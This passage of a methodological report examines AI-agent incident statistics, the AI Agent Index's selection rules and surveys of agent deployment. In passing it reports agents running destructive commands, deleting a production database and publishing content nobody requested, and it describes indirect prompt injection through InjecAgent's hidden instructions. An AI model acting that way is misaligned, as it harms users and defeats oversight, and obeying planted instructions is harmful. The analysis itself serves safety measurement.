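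Keeping only high-confidence records makes a smaller difference, lowering the main share from 24 to 22 percent (70 of 314). Half of the 22 records removed involved harm, so secondhand reports are more likely than the rest to describe real damage.

### Disputed causal roles

Deciding whether an agent acted is sometimes hard. If an assistant fetches a web page without being asked, and the request leaks data, the registry counts that as agent action because no person made a choice in between. Others could say that an attacker acted and the assistant was the target. The curator flagged 113 records, nearly a quarter of the catalog, as debatable in this way.

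The researchers tested how much those judgments affect the share of records with harm. Of the 380 records in which an agent acted, 65 have the flag. Dropping them leaves 100 cases of harm among 315 records, or 32 percent instead of 33. At the extremes, moving every disputed record with harm out of the agent-acted group and every disputed record without harm into it lowers the share to 27 percent, and the opposite choices raise it to 42 percent. This range applies to the 33 percent figure, which includes non-generative machines, not to the 24 percent in the main analysis.

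That test covers only the doubts the curator noticed. One curator made or settled all the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, then checked all 487 records. This is a good way to catch slips, but it can't show whether two people working separately would agree, so the researchers report no agreement statistic. The MIT tracker's two reviewers agreed only modestly on severity when they worked independently, which suggests that the true range could be wider.

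### Why more autonomy seems to mean more harm

The registry also grades autonomy by the most independent action the agent took in each incident, regardless of how the product was marketed. An assistant acts within the user's immediate request. An approval-gated copilot needs explicit confirmation before a consequential step. A semi-autonomous agent takes several such steps on its own within a task the user delegated. A fully autonomous agent keeps running with nobody checking its actions as it goes, like a bot from 2022 that selected text from what it monitored and posted it.

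In the main population, the share of incidents with realized harm is 8 percent for assistants, 8 percent for approval-gated copilots, 24 percent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. The share for fully autonomous agents is almost seven times the share for assistants, but this doesn't necessarily mean that full autonomy makes an agent almost seven times as dangerous.

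However, the routes to disclosure also differ by autonomy level. The paper's appendix breaks down the 336 records by both disclosure route and autonomy level, so readers can calculate what share of the records at each level are attacks in the wild or safety failures.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | With realized harm | In the wild or safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
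| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) |

The last two columns nearly match, so knowing only how each event became public would be enough to predict most of the pattern. The route to disclosure is a confounder. It varies with both autonomy and harm, so a comparison of the two also reflects its influence.

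Most of the difference in harm rates between the four categories disappears when records with the same route are compared. Among attacks in the wild and safety failures, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records about assistants, 2 of 2 about approval-gated copilots, 40 of 52 about semi-autonomous agents and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous ones. Among disclosures and demonstrations, the figures were 1 of 76, 0 of 23, 0 of 117 and 2 of 26, in the same order. The remaining differences are inconsistent. Among attacks in the wild, harm occurred in all 17 records about fully autonomous agents and in 24 of 35 about semi-autonomous ones. Among safety failures, the share was somewhat lower for fully autonomous agents, at 13 of 16 compared with 16 of 17.

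Direct standardization gives each autonomy level a single, comparable harm share. It takes the harm share for each route within a level, then averages those shares using the same mix of routes for every level. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports standardized shares of 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, from assistants to fully autonomous agents. Standardizing shrinks the gap between those two levels from 46 points to 3, and semi-autonomous agents now have the lowest share.

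Those four figures cover the full catalog, so they can't be compared directly with 8, 8, 24 and 54 percent, which cover only the 336 records. They are higher overall partly because attacks in the wild and safety failures make up 41 percent of the full catalog but only 28 percent of the 336 records. Applying the same method to the 336 records gives about 23, 28, 22 and 32 percent. Even the 32 percent depends heavily on two records, one disclosure and one demonstration, which contribute about six percentage points. The figure for approval-gated copilots is weaker still because it depends on one attack in the wild and one safety failure.

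The researchers' data are compatible with a strong effect of autonomy on harm, and also with none. A fully autonomous agent may be more likely to do damage before anyone can step in, and that damage may be why the event surfaced as a safety failure rather than as a researcher's report. In that case, the route is partly a result of autonomy, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect one wanted to measure. The researchers therefore treat the breakdown by route as a description of how events were found, not as a causal correction.

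### Why there is no failure rate

The 24 percent figure is a share of the incidents and near misses that became public, not a rate across all agent use. The denominator excludes sessions in which an agent worked without trouble and failures that nobody disclosed. It also includes few of the attacks that a safeguard stopped, since these are seldom reported.

The share of records involving harm also depends on how much security research is published, so more research can make agents look safer even if their behavior doesn't change. If security researchers had published none of the 242 disclosures and demonstrations in the main population, 78 of the remaining 94 records would involve harm, or 83 percent. If they had published twice as many, with the same few harmful cases among them, the share would fall to about 14 percent.

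The largest source in the main population is Embrace the Red, a security research site that accounts for 75 records, more than a fifth of the total. Its work appears in *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper on more than two dozen flaws that a project documented in AI coding assistants in August 2025. None of the 75 records involved realized harm, so removing them raises the share with realized harm from 24 to 31 percent. Removing the ten largest sources cuts the population in half and leaves 67 of 166 records with harm, or 40 percent.

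This dependence makes the usual margin of error misleading. A standard formula that treats the 336 records as independent gives a range of 20 to 29 percent for the share. Resampling whole websites, to allow for similarities among records from the same publisher, widened the range to 15 to 38 percent. Even that range may be too narrow, because one research team can publish on several sites. It also reflects only uncertainty within the collection, not how far the collection differs from what agents do in the world.

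Three weeks after the freeze, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, many were not yet public, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Adding 10,000 harmless episodes as separate records would lower the registry's share of real harm from 24 percent to below 1 percent. The registry's merge rules would probably combine many of them, but then the share would depend on how the curator separated one event from another.

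Aviation safety reports have had the same problem for decades. US pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, and they receive limited immunity from penalties if they file within ten days. The FAA, the country's aviation regulator, considers these reports very effective for identifying hazards but generally advises against using them to determine distributions or trends, because many things affect whether someone files one. There is even less reason to treat the registry as complete, since most of its sources had their own reasons to publish and no scheme gave other people an incentive to report.

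The registry's owners also have a commercial interest in customers worrying about agents. Anaconda (2026) announced on August 4, a month before the freeze, that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells security software for AI agents and is named on the registry's website. The researchers disclose the conflict of interest, and they used the lowest of their four shares in the main analysis, although a higher one would probably have helped sales more. But staff of the same employer decided what to collect and how to label it, and a planned process for independent corrections was not yet running when they froze the data.

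### What the records are good for

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats public databases as a hard lower bound on harm, since the true total can't be smaller than what they have recorded. If the registry's sources and labels are right, there have been at least 81 events since 2022 in which a generative system acted and someone was harmed as a result.

The real number is surely higher than the registry's minimum. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), an analysis from the security company Cyera, counted 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an autonomous AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. The registry has 87 harmful safety failures over a longer period, and only 34 in which a generative system acted. Cyera sells security products and its analysts looked for cases relevant to businesses, so the totals aren't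 fully comparable, but they suggest that the real number is much higher.

The researchers mainly intend the records for checking whether safety tests cover the ways agents have failed. They demonstrate this with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that combine 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The researchers matched the tools to the registry's 12 kinds of system and found that the cases covered workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents, but not the other nine. The cases also didn't test for failures that happen without an attacker, and the registry has 92 safety failures of this kind.

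The gap is real, but its size depends on the definition of an agent. Of the 92 safety failures, 44 involved machines without generative AI, a count obtained by subtracting the paper's figures for generative systems from those for all agents that acted. A test suite for language models can't reasonably be expected to cover a vehicle's perception or control. A generative system acted in 38 of the other 48 failures, for example by running destructive commands or publishing things nobody had asked it to publish. Those 38 are the fairer comparison with InjecAgent, and a tester could use them to write new cases without knowing how common such failures are.

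The records are less useful for studying permissions and safeguards. In 390 of the 487, the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed, and the field for an agent's access to tools reads "unknown" in every record. To learn whether approval prompts or narrower permissions prevent damage, a company would need data from inside deployments that covers both the actions that went wrong and the ones that a control blocked.

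## The AI Agent Index and its changed entry rules

Incident registries list failures, so anyone who wants a failure rate needs a separate list of agents. The AI Agent Index, which academic researchers have compiled twice, is one candidate. The first edition listed 67 systems as of the end of 2024, and the second listed 30 as of the end of 2025. The total fell because the entry rules changed, even though companies were releasing agents faster than before. Staufer and colleagues, who compiled the second edition, found that 24 of their 30 agents came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

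### The 2024 rules

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used Chan's four characteristics of agency to select systems, without choosing a definition of "agent". To qualify, a system needed meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could search the web, and had to be a deployed product or competitive open-source software. The index excluded language models on their own, most toolkits for building agents, and programs with one narrow job, such as proposing fixes to a code repository. It also allowed exceptions, and included a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released.

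These rules produced a mixed group. Academic labs had developed 18 of the 67 systems, and 50 specialized in software engineering or operating a computer. The index also had categories for scientific research and robotics. Casper and colleagues often found it hard to decide whether a system qualified, and they warned that having an index did not mean the field could be neatly classified. They advised later researchers to limit either the breadth or the depth of such a survey, for instance by requiring more agency or a larger expected effect on society.

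### The 2025 tests

Staufer and colleagues followed that advice. They used the research modes of three chatbots to find 95 candidates, checked the list against other catalogs, and applied three groups of tests.

A candidate first had to pass all four tests of agency:

- **Autonomy.** It can do most tasks independently but may need a person's input on critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity.** It can take a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
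- **Environmental interaction.** It has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them, and it can choose its tools.
- **Generality.** It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

Staufer and colleagues equate the autonomy requirement with level 2 on Feng's scale, where the user and the agent plan and work together. The match is loose, because an agent that does most of the work and consults a person only on critical decisions seems closer to level 3 or 4. A strict reading of the requirement would therefore exclude some products that fit level 2.

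The candidate then had to pass one of three tests of impact. The first was public interest, which required at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 GitHub stars. The second was whether the developer was worth at least $1 billion. The third was whether the developer belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), had signed one of two sets of safety commitments, or appeared in an earlier index of AI companies' transparency. Two of the three tests concern the developer, so an obscure product could qualify if it came from a large firm but not if it came from a small one.

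Finally, the candidate had to pass all three tests of practicality: it had to be available to the public, usable with little setup by someone without programming skills, and useful for general purposes.

### What the new rules dropped and added

The general-purpose test excludes agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. This matters a great deal because software was one of the two dominant specialties in 2024. Claude Code is included, although Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent, because it can do other kinds of work by writing and running code. The same test would exclude robot controllers and most research systems. Academic projects also have trouble meeting the requirements for easy setup and impact, and companies developed all 30 agents in the second edition.

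These exclusions would distort an incident rate calculated by dividing the number of incidents in the Agent Incident Registry by the number of agents in the Index. Replit Agent was one of the 95 candidates but not one of the 30 agents chosen, so the numerator would include the deletion of a production database on Replit even though the denominator excluded the product.

The second edition is stricter in some ways, but it also includes products that the 2024 rules had kept out. Systems previously had to exceed the standard set by ChatGPT, which by the end of 2025 had enough agentic features to be an entry itself. The first edition excluded IBM's WatsonX as insufficiently agentic, whereas the second includes IBM's watsonx Orchestrate. Thirteen of the 30 entries are business platforms, most of which let customers build their own agents. Each platform counts as one entry, however many agents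 its customers run.

The shorter list let the researchers examine each product more closely. They recorded 45 fields per agent, up from 33, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They reasoned that the most widely deployed agents probably have the largest effects, and preferred careful human annotation to broader coverage. Their choice is sensible for studying what prominent companies disclose, but the results may not apply to smaller developers, specialized agents or systems that companies use only internally.

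### Four of 13, or four of 30

The second edition's most quoted finding is about safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the language model inside it. An agent's tools, memory and planning can produce behavior that a test of the model alone would miss. Staufer and colleagues found such evaluations for four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The percentage this represents depends on which group of products the four are compared with.

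| Denominator | With an agent-specific evaluation | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous agents | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| All indexed agents | 4 | 30 | 13% |
| Companies with an indexed agent | 3 | 22 | 14% |

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only 4 of 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose such evaluations. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, uses both 13 and 30 as denominators. In the news coverage, heise online's *AI agents* reported the 4 of 13, while Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reported that 25 of 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results and 23 of 30 had no information on third-party testing.

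All four products with evaluations are among the 13 highly autonomous agents, so none of the other 17 agents has one. The share with evaluations is therefore about 31% of the highly autonomous group and 13% of the full list, although "only 4 of 13" may sound like the harsher criticism. A regulator worried about the most independent agents would want the 31% figure, while a buyer choosing from the whole list would want the 13% figure.

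The third row counts companies rather than products because OpenAI developed two of the four products. The two units are easy to confuse. For example, Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, wrote that 13 developers had provided information about safety policies in the first edition, but the 13 were systems, and some developers had more than one.

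The count of four is also uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use has no entry of its own among the 30, although another Gemini product's entry may cover it. Counting only products with their own entries would give 3 of 30, or 10 percent. One of the paper's case studies describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two systems with a dedicated evaluation document, which conflicts with the count of four elsewhere. If documents that mainly evaluate the underlying model also count, leading AI companies publish relevant safety documents for seven of the 30 agents, or 23 percent.

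### One product, several autonomy levels

Staufer and colleagues did not name the 13 highly autonomous agents on the website or in the paper, so outsiders can't easily check the 31 percent figure. Another team might not choose the same 13, because many products operate at several levels of autonomy.

The difference is largest for business platforms. An employee building an agent chooses what should trigger it, which actions it may take and when it must ask for approval. An AI assistant may suggest parts of the design, but the employee directs the work, so this stage is at level 1 or 2. Once the employee turns the agent on, a new email or a changed database record can start it, and it may finish the task with nobody involved, so this stage is at levels 3 to 5. Salesforce's platform, for example, is at level 1 during design, and the agent it produces is at level 3.

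Staufer and colleagues give HubSpot's Breeze Agents a wider range, from levels 1 to 3 during design to level 5 when they run on automatic triggers. The platform requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set up background agents that act without it.

Chatbots' levels also vary. Perplexity's ordinary search is at level 2 and its Deep Research feature is at level 5. Claude Code ranges from level 1, when it only plans, to level 4, when the user lets it act without asking for approval each time.

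For platforms that build agents, the researchers annotated the most capable agent a customer could readily create. That is reasonable for judging what a product makes possible, but it doesn't measure how customers use it. If most of HubSpot's customers kept the approval step, a count based on the highest available level would overstate the autonomy of the agents in use. A count based on the design stage would understate it and put Salesforce's platform below the Index's entry requirement.

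### Why the two editions don't show a trend

Both editions recorded whether developers disclosed safety information, so it is tempting to compare them.

| Public information found | 2024 edition (67 systems) | 2025 edition (30 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| External safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

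The share of systems with internal evaluations more than doubled between editions, from 5 of 67 to 5 of 30, but the number of such systems did not change. If Casper and colleagues had removed 37 systems without internal evaluations from the 2024 list, its share would also have been 5 of 30, without any developer disclosing anything new.

The changed entry rules probably explain part of the apparent improvement, so the 50 percent in the first row partly reflects how the researchers chose the agents. Casper and colleagues noted that most of the systems with formal, public safety testing came from a few large companies. The 2025 rules favor large companies and drop the academic projects. They also admit products from companies that have signed safety commitments, and these companies are presumably more likely than others to publish a safety policy.

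The researchers also changed the questions, keeping only 9 fields from the first edition unaltered, deriving 16 from older fields and adding 16 new ones. Under the 2025 instructions, annotators could not count an evaluation of the underlying model as an evaluation of the agent unless the developer had put it in the context of the agent. This stricter standard would lower the 2025 figures and the selection of large companies would raise them, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

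The figure for external testing is also unclear. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but they list only three with documented testing. The share would rise from 9 percent to 23 percent if all seven count as tested, but would barely change if only the three do.

The second edition's figures changed after publication. The University of Cambridge press release reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The version presented at a conference in June 2026 reported 227 empty fields and eight such agents, for the same 30 agents as of the same date. In February, browser agents had the highest share of missing safety information, at 64 percent against 63 percent for business platforms. In June, business platforms had a higher share than browser agents, at 66 percent against 60 percent.

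Staufer and colleagues recognize that entry rules can shift a percentage. The share of developers who replied to requests for corrections fell from 36 percent to 23 percent between editions. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of academic groups, which had replied more often. Entry rules could also have affected the disclosure figures. Measuring a trend would require applying one set of rules and questions to both years, or following the products that appear in both editions.

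The evidence that releases accelerated is better, because each edition applies one set of rules to systems of different ages. About half of the 67 systems in the first edition came out in the second half of 2024. But both lists exclude products that had disappeared by the cutoff date, so they overrepresent recent releases, and the true acceleration may be smaller than it appears in the charts.

### A directory of more than 600 "agents"

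When Staufer and colleagues consulted AIAgentsList.com, a commercial directory, it listed more than 600 "agentic" systems and products, about 20 times as many as the Index. Its maker describes it in *AI Agents List*, a post on the software promotion site Product Hunt, as a place to find all AI tools, with new ones added every day.

The directory's broad coverage is useful to shoppers, who can ignore irrelevant results, and to researchers looking for candidates, which is how both editions of the Index used it. The directory can show what companies sell as "agents," roughly what these products cost and what kinds of work they are supposed to do. Its total is a poor measure of how many agents exist, because its maker aims to include all AI tools and has little reason to reject a chatbot. Growth in the total may also reflect how quickly the maker adds listings.

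The Index is better for questions about prominent, general-purpose products, such as whether users can stop them or outsiders have tested them. It can't be used to estimate how common those safeguards are across the market. Dividing the four products with agent-specific evaluations by the directory's 600 listings would give 0.7 percent, but nobody has checked the other listings for them.

Neither list measures how much agents are used. A product counts as one entry whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million, and so does a platform on which customers have built thousands of agents. Calculating an incident rate would require figures on how many organizations run these products or how much work the agents do.

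## Business surveys of agent deployment

Business surveys count the companies that use agents, while the AI Agent Index counts products, so surveys could supply a denominator that the Index can't. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asks executives at large US companies about agents every quarter. The share that reported deploying them rose from 11 percent in early 2025 to 42 percent by September, fell to 26 percent by the end of the year, and rose to 54 percent by March 2026. It is unlikely that so many companies switched off their agents in the autumn and even more switched them on by spring, so part of the change probably came from the survey itself.

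### Five quarters of answers

In its survey for the first quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) asked 130 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, "In what capacity is your organization engaging with AI agents?" They could answer that they were exploring the possibility, piloting agents or deploying them. KPMG published no definition of an agent with the results, so the executives may each have used their own.

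| Quarter | Respondents | Exploring | Piloting | Deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 130 | 25% | 65% | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | 130 | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| Q3 2025 | 130 | 2% | 55% | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | 130, or 305 | About 12%, by subtraction | 62% | 26% |
| Q1 2026 | 237 | 14% ("experimenting") | 30% | 54% |

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) described the 33 percent in June as companies that had deployed "at least some agents," and KPMG used the same phrase for the 42 percent in September. A company with one agent in one department would qualify.

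KPMG's third-quarter press release, *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), also reported that 95 percent of technology departments were using agents. If only 42 percent of companies had deployed agents, the 95 percent figure must either cover only those companies or include pilots, which would bring the possible total to 97 percent.

### Why reported deployment fell

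KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reported the drop to 26 percent and argued that it did not match what the firm saw among leading companies. Steve Chase, who runs KPMG's AI work, said that leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent." That was his interpretation, and nobody can check whether respondents' definitions changed, because KPMG reported no question about what they meant by an agent.

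The other answers fit Chase's account fairly well. As deployment fell by 16 percentage points, piloting rose by 7 and exploring by about 10. A company that decided its customer service bot was not a true agent might well change its answer back to "exploring."

Chance is a weaker explanation for the 16-point drop. If KPMG had drawn two random samples of 130, the drop would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true drop would probably be between 5 and 27 points. The earlier rise from 33 to 42 percent could be due to chance, because it is smaller than its 12-point margin of error. But these margins assume random samples, and executives who agree to take a consulting firm's survey may not be typical of large companies.

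The 26 percent may come from a different group of people than the 42 percent did, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. KPMG gave the fourth-quarter sample as 130, but the data tables in the same release total 305 people. The text also reports that 44 percent of leaders expected agents to lead some projects, while the table has 46 percent.

The mix of industries in a survey matters because deployment varies widely among them. In early 2026, KPMG's separate industry surveys found that 80 percent of technology companies were deploying agents, compared with 39 percent of asset managers and private equity firms. At those rates, replacing about 51 technology executives with asset managers in a sample of 130 would lower the overall deployment rate by 16 points. That would be a large change, but readers can't rule it out because KPMG's releases don't give the industry mix of the main sample.

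In the same quarter that deployment fell, the share of companies that said they had already changed their entry-level hiring because of agents rose from 18 to 64 percent. That was more than twice the share that reported deploying any agents. A stricter definition of an agent should have lowered both figures. New respondents or a revised questionnaire could explain why they moved in opposite directions.

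Chase's explanation also fits the following quarter poorly. If executives had adopted a stricter definition and kept it, real deployment would have had to more than double in about three months. Stricter definitions may have contributed to the drop, but the published evidence doesn't show that they were the main cause.

### What "deployment" included in 2026

KPMG changed the answer options in the first quarter of 2026. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) combines three groups in the 54 percent: 40 percent were scaling or deploying agents, 9 percent were orchestrating them, and 6 percent were developing systems of multiple agents. (They add up to 55 because of rounding.) The total therefore includes companies whose systems were still in development, but the 40 percent alone is well above the earlier 26 percent, so the new categories can't account for the whole rise.

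The accompanying release, KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), left out the 42 percent and the 26 percent. It described growth from 12 percent in 2024 to 33 percent "by Q2 2024" and 54 percent now. KPMG's slides from June 2025 show that the 33 percent is from the second quarter of 2025. The release also dated the 11 percent to early 2024 instead of early 2025. These are probably careless mistakes, but someone who reads only the release will see steady growth over two years and won't learn that the figure had dropped by more than a third one quarter earlier.

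The US survey had also become part of a new study of 20 countries. TechInformed reported that 14 percent of organizations worldwide were deploying agents and 18 percent were scaling them. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) combined these into 32 percent and listed another 27 percent that were orchestrating several agents. A writer could reasonably report that 14, 32 or 59 percent of organizations had deployed agents, depending on which categories counted as deployment.

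US deployment looked steady the next quarter, at 53 percent of 204 respondents in KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). But among asset managers and private equity firms, it fell from 39 to 19 percent. Each of those two figures comes from 100 people, and a 20-point drop is again larger than chance would normally produce. KPMG did not attribute this drop to better definitions.

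KPMG described its 62 percent figure for the third quarter of 2026 in three ways on the same page: as the share of executives "reporting deployment of AI agents," the share of organizations "building, testing, or deploying" them, and the share "building, developing, or deploying" them. A company that is only testing an agent would count under the second description but not the first.

The 62 percent probably doesn't include ordinary pilots. KPMG compares it with the previous quarter's 53 percent, which it had presented as deployment, and the first-quarter survey had a separate answer for pilots. Counting pilots would have raised the first-quarter total from 54 percent to about 84 percent. The 62 percent may include companies that are building systems, because KPMG had already counted those developing multiple agents.

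That group may even account for the whole increase. KPMG reports that the share developing or implementing multi-agent systems rose from 6 to 25 percent. If the headline figure is still the sum of the same three answers, the other two must have fallen from 47 to 37 percent combined while the headline rose nine points. KPMG would need to publish the separate answers to confirm this. Elsewhere on the page, it describes the 25 percent as companies that "have deployed" such systems.

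### Scaling, experimenting and "agent washing"

McKinsey, another consulting firm, uses a stricter test. Its survey defines "agent" for respondents and separates companies that are scaling agents from those that are only experimenting. According to *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a summary of the 2026 results by the trade publication IDM, an agent must be built on a foundation model, act in the real world, and plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own. This definition would exclude the simple chatbots that McKinsey has elsewhere called rudimentary agents.

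In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue that were scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey collected the 2026 answers between May 4 and June 8, almost the same weeks in which KPMG found 53 percent of large companies deploying agents. The two surveys use the same revenue cutoff, but McKinsey's covers 97 countries and its figure counts only organizations that are scaling agents, so the 13-point gap could come from geography, the stricter definition or both.

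The share also depends on whether McKinsey asks about a department or a tool. Ten percent of respondents reported scaling agents in software engineering, but about 20 percent reported scaling software coding agents. The difference may arise because other departments also use coding agents, or because some respondents don't think of coding tools when asked about agents in general. McKinsey asked the departmental question only of respondents whose organizations regularly used AI in that department, then recalculated the results as shares of the full sample. Dividing by only those respondents would give a higher percentage.

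Defining "agent" in a questionnaire helps only if executives know what their software does. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner accused many vendors of "agent washing," or selling existing assistants, chatbots and automation tools as agents. Gartner said these products lacked "substantial agentic capabilities," CIO Dive reported. An executive who trusts a vendor's label will report an agent deployment even if the software only answers questions.

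Vendors' labels could affect almost every answer in KPMG's survey. In the third quarter of 2025, 41 percent of companies planned to buy ready-made agents and 57 percent planned to combine bought agents with ones built in-house, so 98 percent expected to buy at least some. If vendors relabel a chatbot as an agent, reported deployment can rise without any customer installing anything new. It can fall again when customers become more skeptical, which is one way Chase's explanation could be right.

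All three firms have a commercial interest in what they report. KPMG sells agent products and advice on using them, so it benefits from reporting that deployment is rising, or from claiming that leaders who report fewer agents are becoming more ambitious. McKinsey sells advice to companies that have experimented with AI but not yet made money from it. Technology buyers pay Gartner to help them choose among vendors, so its skepticism is useful to its business. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to want the full questionnaire, especially when a firm uses a press release to explain away an inconvenient result.

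### The Census Bureau starts a new series

The US Census Bureau, which does not sell agents, handled a change of definition more openly. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey measures the use of AI in general. The survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks until November 2025, when the bureau changed the quoted phrase to "in any of its business functions."

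The old wording had confused some respondents. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by the payments company Ramp, quotes the bureau's explanation that some did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others first answered no, then mentioned in interviews that they used AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp also has an interest here, since it sells spending software and publishes a rival measure based on what businesses pay for.

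Reported AI use rose from 10 percent of businesses in September, under the old question, to 17.3 percent in November, under the new one, an increase of 73 percent according to a comparison by Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the wording rather than a surge in use. The earlier trend supports this explanation. Under the old question, use had taken about 20 months to climb from 4.6 to 10 percent, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a month. Two more months at that pace would have added about half a point, compared with the reported rise of about seven points.

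The effect of the new wording varied widely by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) found that reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. A factory that used AI only in its marketing department would have answered no before November and yes afterward, whereas a law firm that drafted documents with AI may have answered yes both times. Multiplying all the old figures by 1.73 to join the two series would therefore give the wrong history for most industries.

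The bureau treats the new question as the start of a new series, which makes the break clear to everyone. Ramp reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it gave up the ability to track growth since 2023. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reported use between 17 and 20 percent under the new question from December 2025 to May 2026, and those figures can be compared with one another.

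About 20,000 businesses answered each two-week round of the survey in late 2025, so a jump of seven points couldn't plausibly be chance. Nonresponse is a bigger concern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 117,000 responding businesses, but the response rate was only around 10 percent. The bureau adjusts its weights for nonresponse, but no adjustment can guarantee that businesses that don't reply use AI as much as similar businesses that do reply.

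### "Virtual agents" in the Census questions

The Census survey doesn't provide a count of agents. Its original question listed "virtual agents" as one example of AI, alongside machine learning, natural language processing and voice recognition. A business that used only a virtual agent would therefore give the same "yes" answer as one that used only machine learning.

A more detailed supplement, which the bureau began collecting in December 2023, came closer to measuring agent use. The *Proposed Supplement Questions* listed "virtual agents or chat bots" as a single answer among the technologies a business could select. Combining the two made sense at the time, because in business software a virtual agent often means a program that talks to customers. But a shop with a bot that recites its opening hours and a company with software that issues refunds would check the same box, and the total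 can't be divided afterward.

In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) found that virtual agents and chatbots were among the most common uses of AI. A researcher who used this category as an early measure of agent deployment would start with a high figure made up largely of chatbots. Later surveys with a stricter definition might then seem to show a decline.

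When the bureau tested its questions, the most common difficulty was deciding what qualified as AI, so it added a link to a definition. Deciding what qualifies as an agent is at least as hard for executives. Listing examples can also affect the answers. The European Union's business survey asks about eight specific AI technologies. Using European patterns, the St. Louis Fed economists estimated that 34 percent of US firms would report using AI for any purpose, twice the share measured by the new Census question. They suggest that the bureau's single general question may miss a substantial share of the use that a list would find.

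### Firms, workers and billion-dollar companies

In May 2026, the Census Bureau estimated that just under 20 percent of US businesses used any AI. KPMG's survey that month found that 53 percent of organizations were deploying AI agents. Every company with an AI agent uses AI, so both figures can't be true of the same companies.

The Census and KPMG surveys cover very different firms. About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, and the Census sample includes many of them. KPMG surveys only companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Large firms use AI more, and they also have more places to use it, so they are more likely to be able to answer yes because of a single department. KPMG's phrase "54% of organizations" omits the revenue minimum, which appears near the end of the release.

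Weighting can change a figure even when the sample and question stay the same. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that the 18 percent of firms that used AI in a business function employed 32 percent of workers. Allen compares this kind of survey with an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, in which firms that had adopted AI accounted for 78 percent of employment. The Atlanta Fed survey has more large firms in its sample and covers seven categories of technology. Counting firms suits a regulator who wants to know how many companies need guidance, while weighting by employment suits one who wants to know how many people work at firms that use AI.

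### The same incidents divided by different surveys

Suppose there are 1,000 large companies and their agents cause 100 incidents every quarter. The table divides those incidents by the number of companies that would be deploying agents under KPMG's percentages.

| Quarter | Share deploying | Deploying companies | Incidents | Incidents per 100 deploying companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 420 | 100 | 23.8 |
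| Q4 2025 | 26% | 260 | 100 | 38.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | 540 | 100 | 18.5 |

The rate rises by 62 percent in the first step and falls by 52 percent in the second, although the number of incidents never changes. An analyst who trusted the survey might conclude that agents became much more dangerous over the winter and that companies fixed the problem by spring. If the analyst used only the 40 percent who were "scaling/deploying" in early 2026, the rate would be 25 per 100 companies, a fall of 35 percent rather than 52 percent.

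To an analyst who relied on KPMG's March 2026 release, agents would seem to have become steadily safer, with no scare. With deployment at 12, 33 and then 54 percent, the same 100 incidents give rates of 83, 30 and 18.5 per 100 companies deploying agents. Some of the dates attached to these rates would be wrong.

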